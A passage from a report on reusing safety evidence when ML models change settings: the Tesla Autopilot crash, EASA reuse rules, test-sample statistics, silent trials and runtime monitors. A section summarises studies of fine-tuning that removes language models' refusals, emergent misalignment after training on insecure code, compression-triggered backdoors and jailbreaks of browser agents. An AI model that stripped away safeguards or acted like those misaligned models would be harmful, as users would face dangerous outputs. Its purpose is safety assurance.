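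Mobileye made the same point shortly after the crash became public. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* quotes a Mobileye spokesman as saying that automatic emergency braking was "defined as rear-end collision avoidance, and is designed specifically for that". Mobileye did not expect its systems to detect vehicles turning across a car's path until 2018.

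Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot itself, using dozens of internal and external components. It said that since January 2016 the system had been able to brake for anything blocking the road ahead, provided that radar data confirmed the obstacle. In this case the trailer's side was high and white, and its radar signal resembled that of an overhead sign.

If Tesla's account is right, it used Mobileye's component to build a braking function that went beyond what Mobileye had designed, so Mobileye's tests could not show whether that function worked. Krisher (2016), in *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use*, reports that Mobileye did not know whether Tesla had modified the system.

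This limitation was known by 2011, when an industry research project published test results in which automatic braking could not reliably respond to crossing vehicles. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers about their systems, and none had designed theirs to do so. It also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. NHTSA concluded that the Tesla's braking had worked as designed and closed its investigation without finding a defect.

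### The driver as a safety component

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, looked more closely at how Tesla let people use the system. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that Tesla's design contributed by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the company had warned against.

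Autopilot's safety depended on two assumptions about its use, the first being that drivers would use it only on suitable roads. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for "highways and limited-access roads". A limited-access road has entry and exit ramps, so no traffic crosses it. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions and private driveways, but as one NTSB member pointed out, it was arguably a highway. NHTSA noted that Tesla's manual was less specific than BMW's, which stated plainly that BMW's cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic.

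Tesla could have enforced this condition instead of only stating it in the manual. Its software already identified the type of road and limited the car's speed accordingly. On this road, it would have let Autopilot drive at up to 90 mph.

The second assumption was that the driver would be watching the road. NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 119 km/h, the car would cover about 230 metres in that time, normally enough for an alert driver to stop. But Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven visual warnings, and each time the driver touched the wheel soon enough to keep the system running. The NTSB pointed out that drivers can touch the wheel without looking at the road, so wheel contact was a poor measure of attention.

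Mobileye told investors that it had objected to hands-free driving in May 2015, a year before the crash, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had then promised that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate and said the companies had fallen out because Tesla was developing its own vision system. Reuters could not confirm that the conversations took place, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016).

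The Williston crash is only partly a case of reuse beyond a supplier's stated assumptions. Mobileye's public statement about crossing vehicles came after the crash, its earlier warning is disputed, and Mobileye kept working with Tesla for months after the hands-free version went on sale. But both companies understood that the driver had to handle whatever the system could not detect. Tesla expanded the system's role by letting it steer for minutes at a time, which made drivers less likely to handle what it missed.

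A track test with a crossing truck would have exposed the braking limit, and such tests already existed. Tesla would have learned more about driver inattention by watching ordinary owners use Autopilot for several weeks. NHTSA found that Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might be distracted or even fall asleep, and judged their precautions adequate. The NTSB's contrary view seems more convincing, given how little the driver at Williston had to do to keep the system running.

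NHTSA reported that crashes per mile fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed its automatic steering. This figure covers all driving in those cars, whether or not the automatic steering was on, so it is weak evidence of how safe Autopilot was on roads with cross traffic.

In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time before Autopilot's first warning and temporarily locked out drivers who received three warnings. It did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was meant for, a step the NTSB recommended a year later. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports that Autopilot was still not designed for cross traffic and that Tesla still let drivers use it there. Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's vision system with its own, so changing the component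 had not removed the problem.

Braking at junctions has improved since then. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported that the American Automobile Association had tested four new cars. The cars avoided collisions in standard junction tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

### Language models after fine-tuning

The developer of a language model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tests whether it does. An integrator may then fine-tune the model for a particular job, such as answering customers' questions, and might reasonably assume that harmless training examples leave the refusals intact.

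In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on a popular set of ordinary instructions, then gave them hundreds of harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 6 to 32 per cent, and Llama 2's rose from under 1 to 16 per cent. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate from about 2 to 89 per cent.

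Some of the same researchers later found a likely reason. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If fine-tuning changes those words, the model may go on to give the harmful answer it would otherwise have refused. Refusals survived much better when the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the start of an answer.

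Repeating the developer's refusal tests on the fine-tuned model would have exposed this problem, but other changes are harder to find. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. It still refused most harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would have made it look fairly safe. The integrator would also have needed to ask open-ended questions unrelated to code.

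Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in each example asked for the code for a computer security class. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in affected models.

Some safety properties survive deliberate attempts to remove them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological weapons from the data before training their models. This protection held through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, far more than other protections could withstand. Safety evidence may therefore last longer for a model trained without dangerous knowledge than for one only taught to refuse. Filtering works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge,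 and it must be done before the model is trained.

### Compression and new applications

Integrators often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. Both change the model, although people may think of them as engineering details.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested five compression methods on three language models and measured eight properties, including toxicity, fairness and privacy. Models with 4-bit weights behaved about as well as the originals, and some improved on ethics and fairness. Models with 3-bit weights behaved much worse. Pruning half the weights also made behaviour significantly worse. Evidence about the original model may therefore be a good guide to a mildly compressed one, but the integrator can't know how much compression is safe without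 testing.

An attacker can also make a model that misbehaves only after compression. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap*, using a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. In one test, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. A buyer who tested only the full-sized model would miss the fault. To find it, the buyer would have to test the exact compressed file that the product will use.

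A model can behave unsafely in a new application even if its weights stay the same. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave chat models control of a web browser. The models often carried out harmful tasks that they would have refused to help with in a conversation. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 out of 100 harmful tasks. GPT-4o's developer had trained it mainly to refuse in conversation, and those refusals did not reliably extend to actions in a browser. An integrator could have discovered this by testing the complete agent with harmful tasks on copies of real websites.

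The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar weakness. They had not learned the dangerous information, but they could still use it if it appeared in the prompt. An integrator who connected such a model to a search engine could supply what the developer had filtered out, without changing the weights.

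## Which evidence carries over when an approved model changes projects?

EASA's 2024 concept paper lists the objectives that an applicant has to meet for a machine-learning system, such as showing that the labels on a set of images are accurate. One section marks which objectives apply again when somebody reuses a model. EASA wrote this section before it had approved any machine-learning system, so it reflects engineering judgement rather than experience of reuse.

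### The impact assessment

Before building a trained model into a new system, the applicant has to assess the effects of reusing it. EASA calls this objective RU-01 and wants the assessment to consider:

- whether the model's intended behaviour suits the new task
- whether the old and new operational design domains (ODDs) are compatible
- whether the model performs well enough for the new requirements
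- whether the technical documents are adequate
- whether a licence or a law restricts the reuse, which is mainly a concern with bought-in models
- how rigorous the new development has to be

The applicant then uses the results to plan the rest of the work.

A performance figure from an earlier project is more useful for rejecting a model than for accepting it. Suppose a new project requires correct results on 99 per cent of approaches. If the model was correct on only 97 per cent at its first airport, the operator would need a good reason to expect better at the second. A figure of 99.5 per cent would justify further work, but the second airport could still be harder.

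The required rigour depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which uses the same A-to-E scale as flight software. If a company developed a model at DAL D and wants to use it in a DAL C system, EASA lets it keep any records that already satisfy the stricter level. The company may also use reverse engineering, producing missing documents by studying the finished model. This would work well for a missing description of the model's architecture, but it couldn't make up for weak testing. For example, EASA suggests that a less critical model might share some data between its training and test sets. The model has already seen that shared data in training, so the company would have to collect new test data.

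### What each change reopens

EASA's table has a row for each objective and a column for each of four changes: a new place, a new function, new development tools and a new onboard computer. Where a cell is marked "applicable", the applicant has to show again that the system meets the objective. Other cells are marked "No change expected" or similar, and according to a note, applicants could use the previous project's records as evidence in those cases.

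For a model trained on labelled examples, the table and its notes cover 56 objectives. This is how many apply again after each change:

| Subject of the objectives | Total | New place | New function | New development tools | New onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | 9 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Data | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, and tests of the trained model | 16 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
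| Implementation, and tests on the onboard computer | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Explanations, monitoring and data recording | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Version control and quality assurance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 56 | 44 | 56 | 40 | 27 |

The counts are only a rough guide to effort, because photographing a runway in every season takes a year, while listing the people who need explanations of the model might take a morning.

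Changing only the onboard computer preserves the most evidence. The images, labels and trained weights stay the same, so EASA offers credit for nearly all the work on data and training. But every implementation objective applies, because engineers have to convert the model for the new processor, and the conversion can change its outputs. They run the test images on the new computer and check that the model's properties still hold. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. A graphics processor adds a further problem, because EASA says existing hardware guidance does not cover features such as the complex ways tasks on these chips interfere with each other.

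If a project uses new development tools, the evidence about the data can still be reused. Retraining may produce different weights, so the earlier training evidence can't be reused and all the objectives on training and implementation apply.

Using the model in a new place means redoing all the work on data, because the scenes will be different, and meeting most of the training and testing objectives again. EASA offers credit for only 12 objectives, mostly for decisions that should not depend on the place, such as the model's architecture and the computers used for training.

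When the function changes, no credit carries over for any objective. If a model that detects aircraft now has to detect drones, the old images may contain no drones, or they may contain drones that the labellers treated as background. In the second case, the old training taught the model to ignore drones.

EASA does not say how to combine the columns when a project makes two changes at once. A cautious applicant would meet every objective that either change reopens. For a new place and a new computer, that is 48 of the 56 objectives. Even this may not be enough, because the changes can interact. For example, cluttered scenery at the new airport might give the software more possible runways to examine, and a slower processor might not finish examining them in time.

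### Checks that always apply

Three of the objectives apply after every change because they concern whether the other checks are complete. The applicant has to confirm that the ODD and data sets are appropriate, that the tests of the trained model are complete, and that those of the finished component are too. EASA calls this "verification of verification". Old records alone aren't enough, because the old and new evidence together have to cover the new project.

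For example, the applicant has to confirm that the tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the ODD has five parameters, such as visibility and the state of the runway's surface, and engineers divide each into four ranges. There are 10 pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each, so the tests need to cover 160 combinations. If the new airport sometimes has snow on the runway, snow can occur with any of the four ranges of the other four parameters. This adds 16 combinations, such as snow with low sun, that the old test plan doesn't cover.

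### Bought-in models and transfer learning

EASA also covers ready-made models from outside suppliers. Some need conversion before they can run on the aircraft's computer, while others come as finished software that the supplier has already verified on a particular computer. In both cases, the integrator can use the supplier's documents to meet most of the objectives for model training. If the documents are inadequate, the integrator must meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the supplier's help.

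The integrator always needs its own labelled test images and has to test the model on the onboard computer. This division of the work is sensible, but EASA wants test data to be independent of training data, and the integrator may not know what data the supplier used for training. If both companies collected images from the internet, the integrator might test the model on images it was trained on. Taking new photographs would avoid this.

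EASA also asks the integrator to identify any functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. This is harder than in ordinary software because a neural network usually has no separate code for each function. If a model detects runways, vehicles and people, the integrator can discard the outputs for vehicles and people, but all three outputs rely on much of the same network. A vehicle beside the runway could still affect where the model places the runway's edge, so the tests should include such scenes.

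Nearly all the objectives apply when a developer retrains an existing model for a related task (transfer learning). The applicant has to prepare new training, validation and test data and repeat the work on training and implementation. EASA mentions credit mainly for methods of explaining the original model, which the applicant has to extend to the new one. Transfer learning can save a lot of data and computing time, but little assurance work. The experiments on language models support repeating the assurance work when most of the network is unchanged, because even harmless fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals.

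### The runway model at airport B

EASA would call moving the runway-finding model from airport A to airport B a change of installation, because the model, aircraft type, camera and onboard computer all stay the same. Suppose airport A's runway is level, 45 metres wide and surrounded by fields, while airport B's is 30 metres wide, slopes uphill by 1 per cent and has a lake beside it.

| Evidence from airport A | At airport B | Main reason |
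|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Re-check | The function is the same, but the narrower, sloping runway may need new limits |
| Images and labels | Redo | The old images show a different runway |
| Training records | Keep | The weights have not changed |
| Performance tests | Redo | Accuracy depends on the scene |
| Robustness tests | Redo | Airport B has new hazards, such as glare from the lake |
| Hardware tests | Keep | The computer and the aircraft type are the same |
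| Explanations | Re-check | The methods still work, but the model may rely on different features of the scene |
| Operating history | Redo | Landings at airport A do not show how the model performs at airport B |

The requirement to warn a pilot who is too high or too low does not change, but the slope may invalidate the way the system meets it. Suppose the system estimates the approach angle from the runway's shape in the image, and its developers only ever considered level runways. A slope of 1 per cent is about 0.6 degrees. From a correct 3-degree approach, the uphill runway looks like a level one seen from 3.6 degrees, so the system would tell the pilot that the aircraft was too high. A pilot who descended until the display showed 3 degrees would really be approaching at about 2.4 degrees. At 3 kilometres from the runway, the aircraft would be too low by:

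3,000 × (tan 3° − tan 2.43°) ≈ 30 metres

The level runway was a hidden assumption that no test at airport A could have revealed. The operator has to add runway slope to the operational design domain (ODD), then either correct for it or limit the system to level runways.

The operator also needs new images, but only for testing if the model is unchanged. The rules for labelling them may need to be stricter. If the camera has 50 pixels per degree, the runway is about 43 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away at airport A and about 29 at airport B. A two-pixel labelling error is then 5 per cent of its width at airport A and 7 per cent at airport B.

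The performance tests are likely to take the most time. If the operator can accept a serious error on at most one approach in 100, the rule used earlier for operating history requires about 300 approaches without a serious error to give 95 per cent confidence. A one-minute approach at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images, but they count as one test because they show nearly the same scene in the same weather. At six approaches a day, the 300 approaches would take 50 days and would still miss most of the year's weather.

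For the robustness tests, engineers can reuse what they know about the camera's noise. But they have to add that noise to images from airport B, where the runway takes up fewer pixels and a small disturbance may matter more. They also need images with low sun reflected in the lake.

The training records are as accurate as before because they describe the same weights. The records of converting the model for the onboard computer also remain valid. So do the heat and vibration tests, unless airport B is hotter or colder than those tests allowed for. The operator should confirm that the system takes no longer to process the new scenes.

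Engineers might have used heatmaps to explain the model's behaviour at airport A. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer, and these might have shown that it relied on the runway's edges. The engineers can use the same method at airport B, but the new heatmaps might show that the model relies on the shore of the lake.

EASA's table has no row for operating history. The count of safe landings has to restart at zero at airport B, but the fault reports from airport A are still useful. If the model sometimes mistook a taxiway for the runway at airport A, the operator knows to look for similar taxiways at airport B.

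If the new tests go badly, the developer may have to retrain the model with images from airport B. The old training records would not apply to the new version. If the operator wanted to use that version at airport A too, the earlier tests from there would not apply either. The operator could keep a separate version for each airport, but somebody would have to make sure each aircraft used the right one.

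### Is the credit in the right places?

The most worrying credit in EASA's table concerns the slope. For a new place, EASA requires the applicant to define the ODD's new ranges, but it expects no new parameters and no validation of the requirements. During validation, experts review whether the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct and complete, so it would be a good opportunity to ask about the slope. One of the mandatory checks includes reassessing the ODD, but the applicant can complete that check only after testing the model. An early review by someone who knows airport B would take little effort and could save months of work.

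EASA also expects no derived requirements when the system is used at a new place. Derived requirements arise during development and can't always be traced to a higher-level requirement. Yet EASA says elsewhere that they can come from defining the operational design domain (ODD), which the applicant has to do again. For example, if the operator decides not to use the system on slopes above 0.5 per cent, the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment need to know.

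Data preparation evidence also gets slightly too much credit after a change of development tools. A newer version of the tools might resize images differently, so the applicant should at least run a quick automated check that the old and new tools produce identical processed images from the same files.

In other places the table looks too strict. A buyer can take credit from a supplier's documents for most of the training objectives, but an operator who moves its own approved model to another airport gets much less credit for them, even though the operator probably has better records and its model has not changed. EASA may have expected applicants to retrain their models for each new place. A preliminary note reads "modifications to previously developed models is not warranted", which could mean that changes are unnecessary or that nobody should count on them. Separate columns for unchanged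 and retrained models would make the table clearer. EASA could also offer partial credit, as the FAA does for reusable software.

None of the four columns clearly covers a project where the ODD stays the same but some conditions become more common. Airport B might be within the approved ODD but have far more haze than airport A, which would raise the overall error rate. EASA requires data sets to reflect the right distribution of conditions, but an applicant might argue that the place had not materially changed and skip that work.

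The table also covers only the model's development. The operator has to consider separately whether an error would be more dangerous at airport B, perhaps because of high ground near the approach, and whether pilots there would use the system differently.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's table is not binding. It appears in Issue 02 of the concept paper, which is early guidance that EASA can apply to individual certification projects through special conditions and similar documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA was already doing this and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They also reported that EASA would initially accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at DAL A or B.

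EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. It covers systems that operate without a person present and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the opening chapters, describes two ideas that could affect reuse. EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, within strict limits on how critical their role can be. It would also allow the use of experience from "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. That could give operating history the place it lacks in the 2024 table.

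The 2024 version, Issue 02, may remain influential because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its new AI rules, bases the work on it. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply these standards to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned year.

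The industry's own standard is also late. European and American committees are writing it together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committees aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* now gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a report on use cases. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to DAL C.

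The draft treats a model and the software that processes its data as a single unit for assurance. This should help with reuse, because an integrator who keeps the model but replaces its image-processing software clearly has a different unit.

The FAA and EASA disagree about which evidence matters most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process. The FAA would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) argued that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

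This disagreement affects reuse because records of the development process are the easiest evidence to take to airport B, and the FAA seems to value them less. When a model moves to a new place, the FAA has the better argument. No record of how Epic trained its first sepsis model could have shown Michigan's doctors how many cases it would miss in their hospital. Process records are more useful against faults that tests are unlikely to trigger, such as one that somebody planted in the training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the regulators do not agree on a common approach soon, companies may have to duplicate their certification work, which could make some AI systems too expensive to introduce.

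## How can a new project test the assumptions, before and during operation?

The operator at airport B needs to run new performance tests on the runway-finding model before using it. These tests can cover only the conditions that arise during the test period, so the project also needs checks that keep running once the model is in service.

### How many test cases?

The integrator first collects local cases with known right answers, in roughly the mix that the new operating profile predicts. The earlier rule for operating history then gives the number needed, with cases in place of hours. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of independent cases, the probability that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which must be 5 per cent or less for 95 per cent confidence:

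(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a detector misses no more than 0.1 per cent of pedestrians, the integrator needs to test it on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

Pictures of empty roads don't count towards this total, because they contain no people to detect. Similarly, a hospital where 7 per cent of stays involve sepsis would need about 43,000 stays to collect 3,000 sepsis cases.

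A sample that matches the natural mix of conditions also contains few examples of the rare ones. If 2 per cent of the pedestrians appear in snow, 3,000 cases include only about 60 in snow. Even if the component misses none of those 60, its miss rate in snow could be as high as 5 per cent. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the first requirement for a set of test cases is that it covers all the essential scenarios. The integrator can collect extra cases in snow and then weight the results by how often it snows.

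The integrator should also set the decision threshold before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that trying several thresholds afterwards and reporting the one with no misses will probably give an overly optimistic result.

### When cases are not independent

An operator could collect 3,000 images very quickly by filming 100 approaches and keeping 30 frames from each. But frames from one approach are not independent, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many separate cases they are worth:

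effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of frames per approach and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same approach. If the model makes no errors on the 3,000 images, the upper limit on its error rate depends heavily on *ρ*:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
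| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 238 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The operator can't estimate *ρ* from a test that produced no errors, so counting approaches is safer. Even separate approaches may be correlated if they all took place in the same week of good weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when an assessor merely suspects that tests are correlated. In their first example, the assessor starts 75 per cent confident that the software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. They calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's starting beliefs.

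If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every success raises this figure. With some doubt about independence, the figure rises at first but eventually falls, even if the software never fails a test. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would very probably have failed at least once in a million tests. If it still hasn't, the assessor has to consider that the test cases may be too easy, that failures may be going unnoticed, or that failures may come in clusters the tests haven't reached yet. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against clustering.

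These are worst-case calculations, so a real assessor need not be as pessimistic. But they are a good reason to spread tests over different seasons, aircraft and times of day instead of running more tests under the same conditions.

### Running the model silently

One way to get realistic cases is to run the model beside the existing process without letting anyone act on its output, which engineers call silent running or shadow mode. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for doing this in pathology laboratories. They explain that a silent trial can reveal a different mix of patients, differences between research data and live data, and inputs that are missing when the model has to run. Missing inputs are easy to overlook in old records. A blood test dated Monday may not have reached the record until Wednesday, but a model tested on the completed record would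 be given the result as if it had been available on Monday.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three heart-imaging models in live use at the Montreal Heart Institute. The models received 607 jobs over about six weeks, and 92 failed, all because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed. A test on prepared images would not have revealed this, but a few days of silent running probably would have. An audit of other models on the same platform found that one model's fact sheet named the wrong type of scan.

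The integrator still needs correct answers to compare with the model's output, and often the simplest way to get them is to wait for the real outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual lengths of stay. Hiding predictions matters because a visible one can change the outcome. If a doctor sees a correct warning and prevents the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm.

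Clinicians' opinions are a weaker substitute. In Montreal, 78 per cent of 638 ratings were positive, but the ratings covered only 15 per cent of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues point out that clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the figure is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

Silent running can't show how people will respond to the model, and it is less informative when the model's actions would change what happens next. A silent braking system can record when it would have braked, but not whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The runway-finding model is well suited to silent running, because pilots at airport B can land by eye with the display switched off while a satellite receiver records the aircraft's true position. The operator would then know how accurate the model was, but not whether pilots would trust it too much.

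Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found no formal guidelines, and that some trials used measures with little clinical value. One of the researchers wants silent trials to become mandatory. Some hospitals already use the results as safety evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation whose silent phase helped staff configure the system and prepare its safety case.

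A silent run is evidence only about the version that ran. This is a particular problem for language models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions and organisations keep changing their prompts and documents. An integrator who changes the model version, prompts or documents should repeat at least part of the run.

### Checks during operation

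Once the model is in use, the project can monitor several things, each of which covers different assumptions:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the operational design domain (ODD) | A measured condition outside its limits, such as poor visibility | Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Inputs unlike the training data, even if nobody knows why | Familiar-looking inputs that now mean something else |
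| Monitor of the model's internal values | Signs that the model is processing an input abnormally | Confident mistakes |
| Comparison with an independent sensor | A disagreement, whatever its cause | Errors that affect both sensors |
| Drift tracking | Gradual changes in the inputs, the alerts or the operating profile | A single dangerous case, or a small change in a rare error |

**ODD rules** are the easiest to understand, but they depend on measuring the conditions correctly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks that leave their ODD, and suggests tracking, among other things, how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), monitors can also detect that a vehicle is approaching an ODD limit and switch it to a more restricted mode, for example by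 slowing it down as fog thickens.

**Monitors of the model** can use its internal calculations or its confidence scores. Confidence scores are least useful for missed objects. *TRIM* (2026) explains that a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection, so there is no score to check.

**An independent sensor** can reveal an assumption that nobody has identified. At airport B, the uphill runway made a correct 3-degree approach look like 3.6 degrees. The image would look normal, so an unfamiliar-input detector would probably accept it. But if the aircraft also calculated its approach angle from satellite positioning, the result would differ from the image-based estimate on every approach. This would give engineers a reason to investigate, although the comparison alone would not show which figure was wrong.

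The benefit depends on how often both sensors fail together. If a camera misses 1 per cent of obstacles and a radar misses 5 per cent, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 per cent. If the radar misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because small objects are hard for both, the figure is ten times as high:

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%

**Drift tracking** compares recent data with earlier data and works well for common events. If a model flags 10 per cent of 200 patients a day, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 2 percentage points, so a lasting rise to 16 per cent would be obvious within days. Rare errors are much harder to track. If the miss rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in a hospital with 1,000 relevant cases a month, the expected number of misses would rise from one to two a month, and staff might not discover either.

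### How often monitors are wrong

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a task very like the one at airport B. They trained a model to find runways in computer-generated images, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The model was wrong on 20 per cent of the images by their fairly strict standard.

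The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a landing. The unfamiliar-input detector measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected extreme values. The third monitor compared values inside the model with those it had produced when it was right. Their published figures give these results:

| Monitor | Model errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejected images on which the model was wrong |
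|---|---|---|---|
| ODD rules | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Monitor of the model's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The last column is the most discouraging, because the first two monitors did hardly any better than random rejection. The model was wrong on 20 per cent of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time. Together the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, whereas rejecting as many at random would have caught about 41 per cent. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

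This comparison slightly understates the value of the ODD rules, which are meant to keep the model within its approved conditions. A model may well be right outside those conditions, but nobody has the evidence to rely on it there. The monitors were also deliberately simple, so better ones may exist.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances to the images. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the unfamiliar-input detector rejected every image. But the detector caught only 16 per cent of the errors under a moderate frosted-glass effect. The monitor of the model's internal values caught 6 per cent of the errors under heavy noise, because the noise that caused the model's errors also affected the values the monitor relied on.

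The ODD rules could not have detected the added fog. The approved conditions required clear daylight, but the data set had no weather information, so the rules checked only position and angle. An integrator should compare the approved conditions with those the monitor measures.

### CUBICS: updating the evidence by situation

Most monitors decide whether to trust the model now. *CUBICS*, a method developed by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, instead uses results from operation to update the safety evidence itself. The model can run silently while it collects them. The method has five steps:

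1. Engineers divide the ODD into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight.
2. They record their assumptions about which situation the model is in. These are uncertain beliefs, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain.
3. For each situation, they record a guarantee, such as "the model detects a pedestrian", as another uncertain belief.
4. Each new success or failure updates the guarantees. If a failure occurs when there is an 80 per cent chance of one situation and a 20 per cent chance of another, the first gets 0.8 of a failure and the second gets 0.2.
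5. The method combines the guarantees into one overall estimate, giving more weight to common situations.

For a situation with *r* successes and *s* failures, the calculation is:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimate = belief + a × uncertainty

Here *a* is the engineers' starting guess, usually 0.5. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate equals the guess. As results accumulate, the guess matters less.

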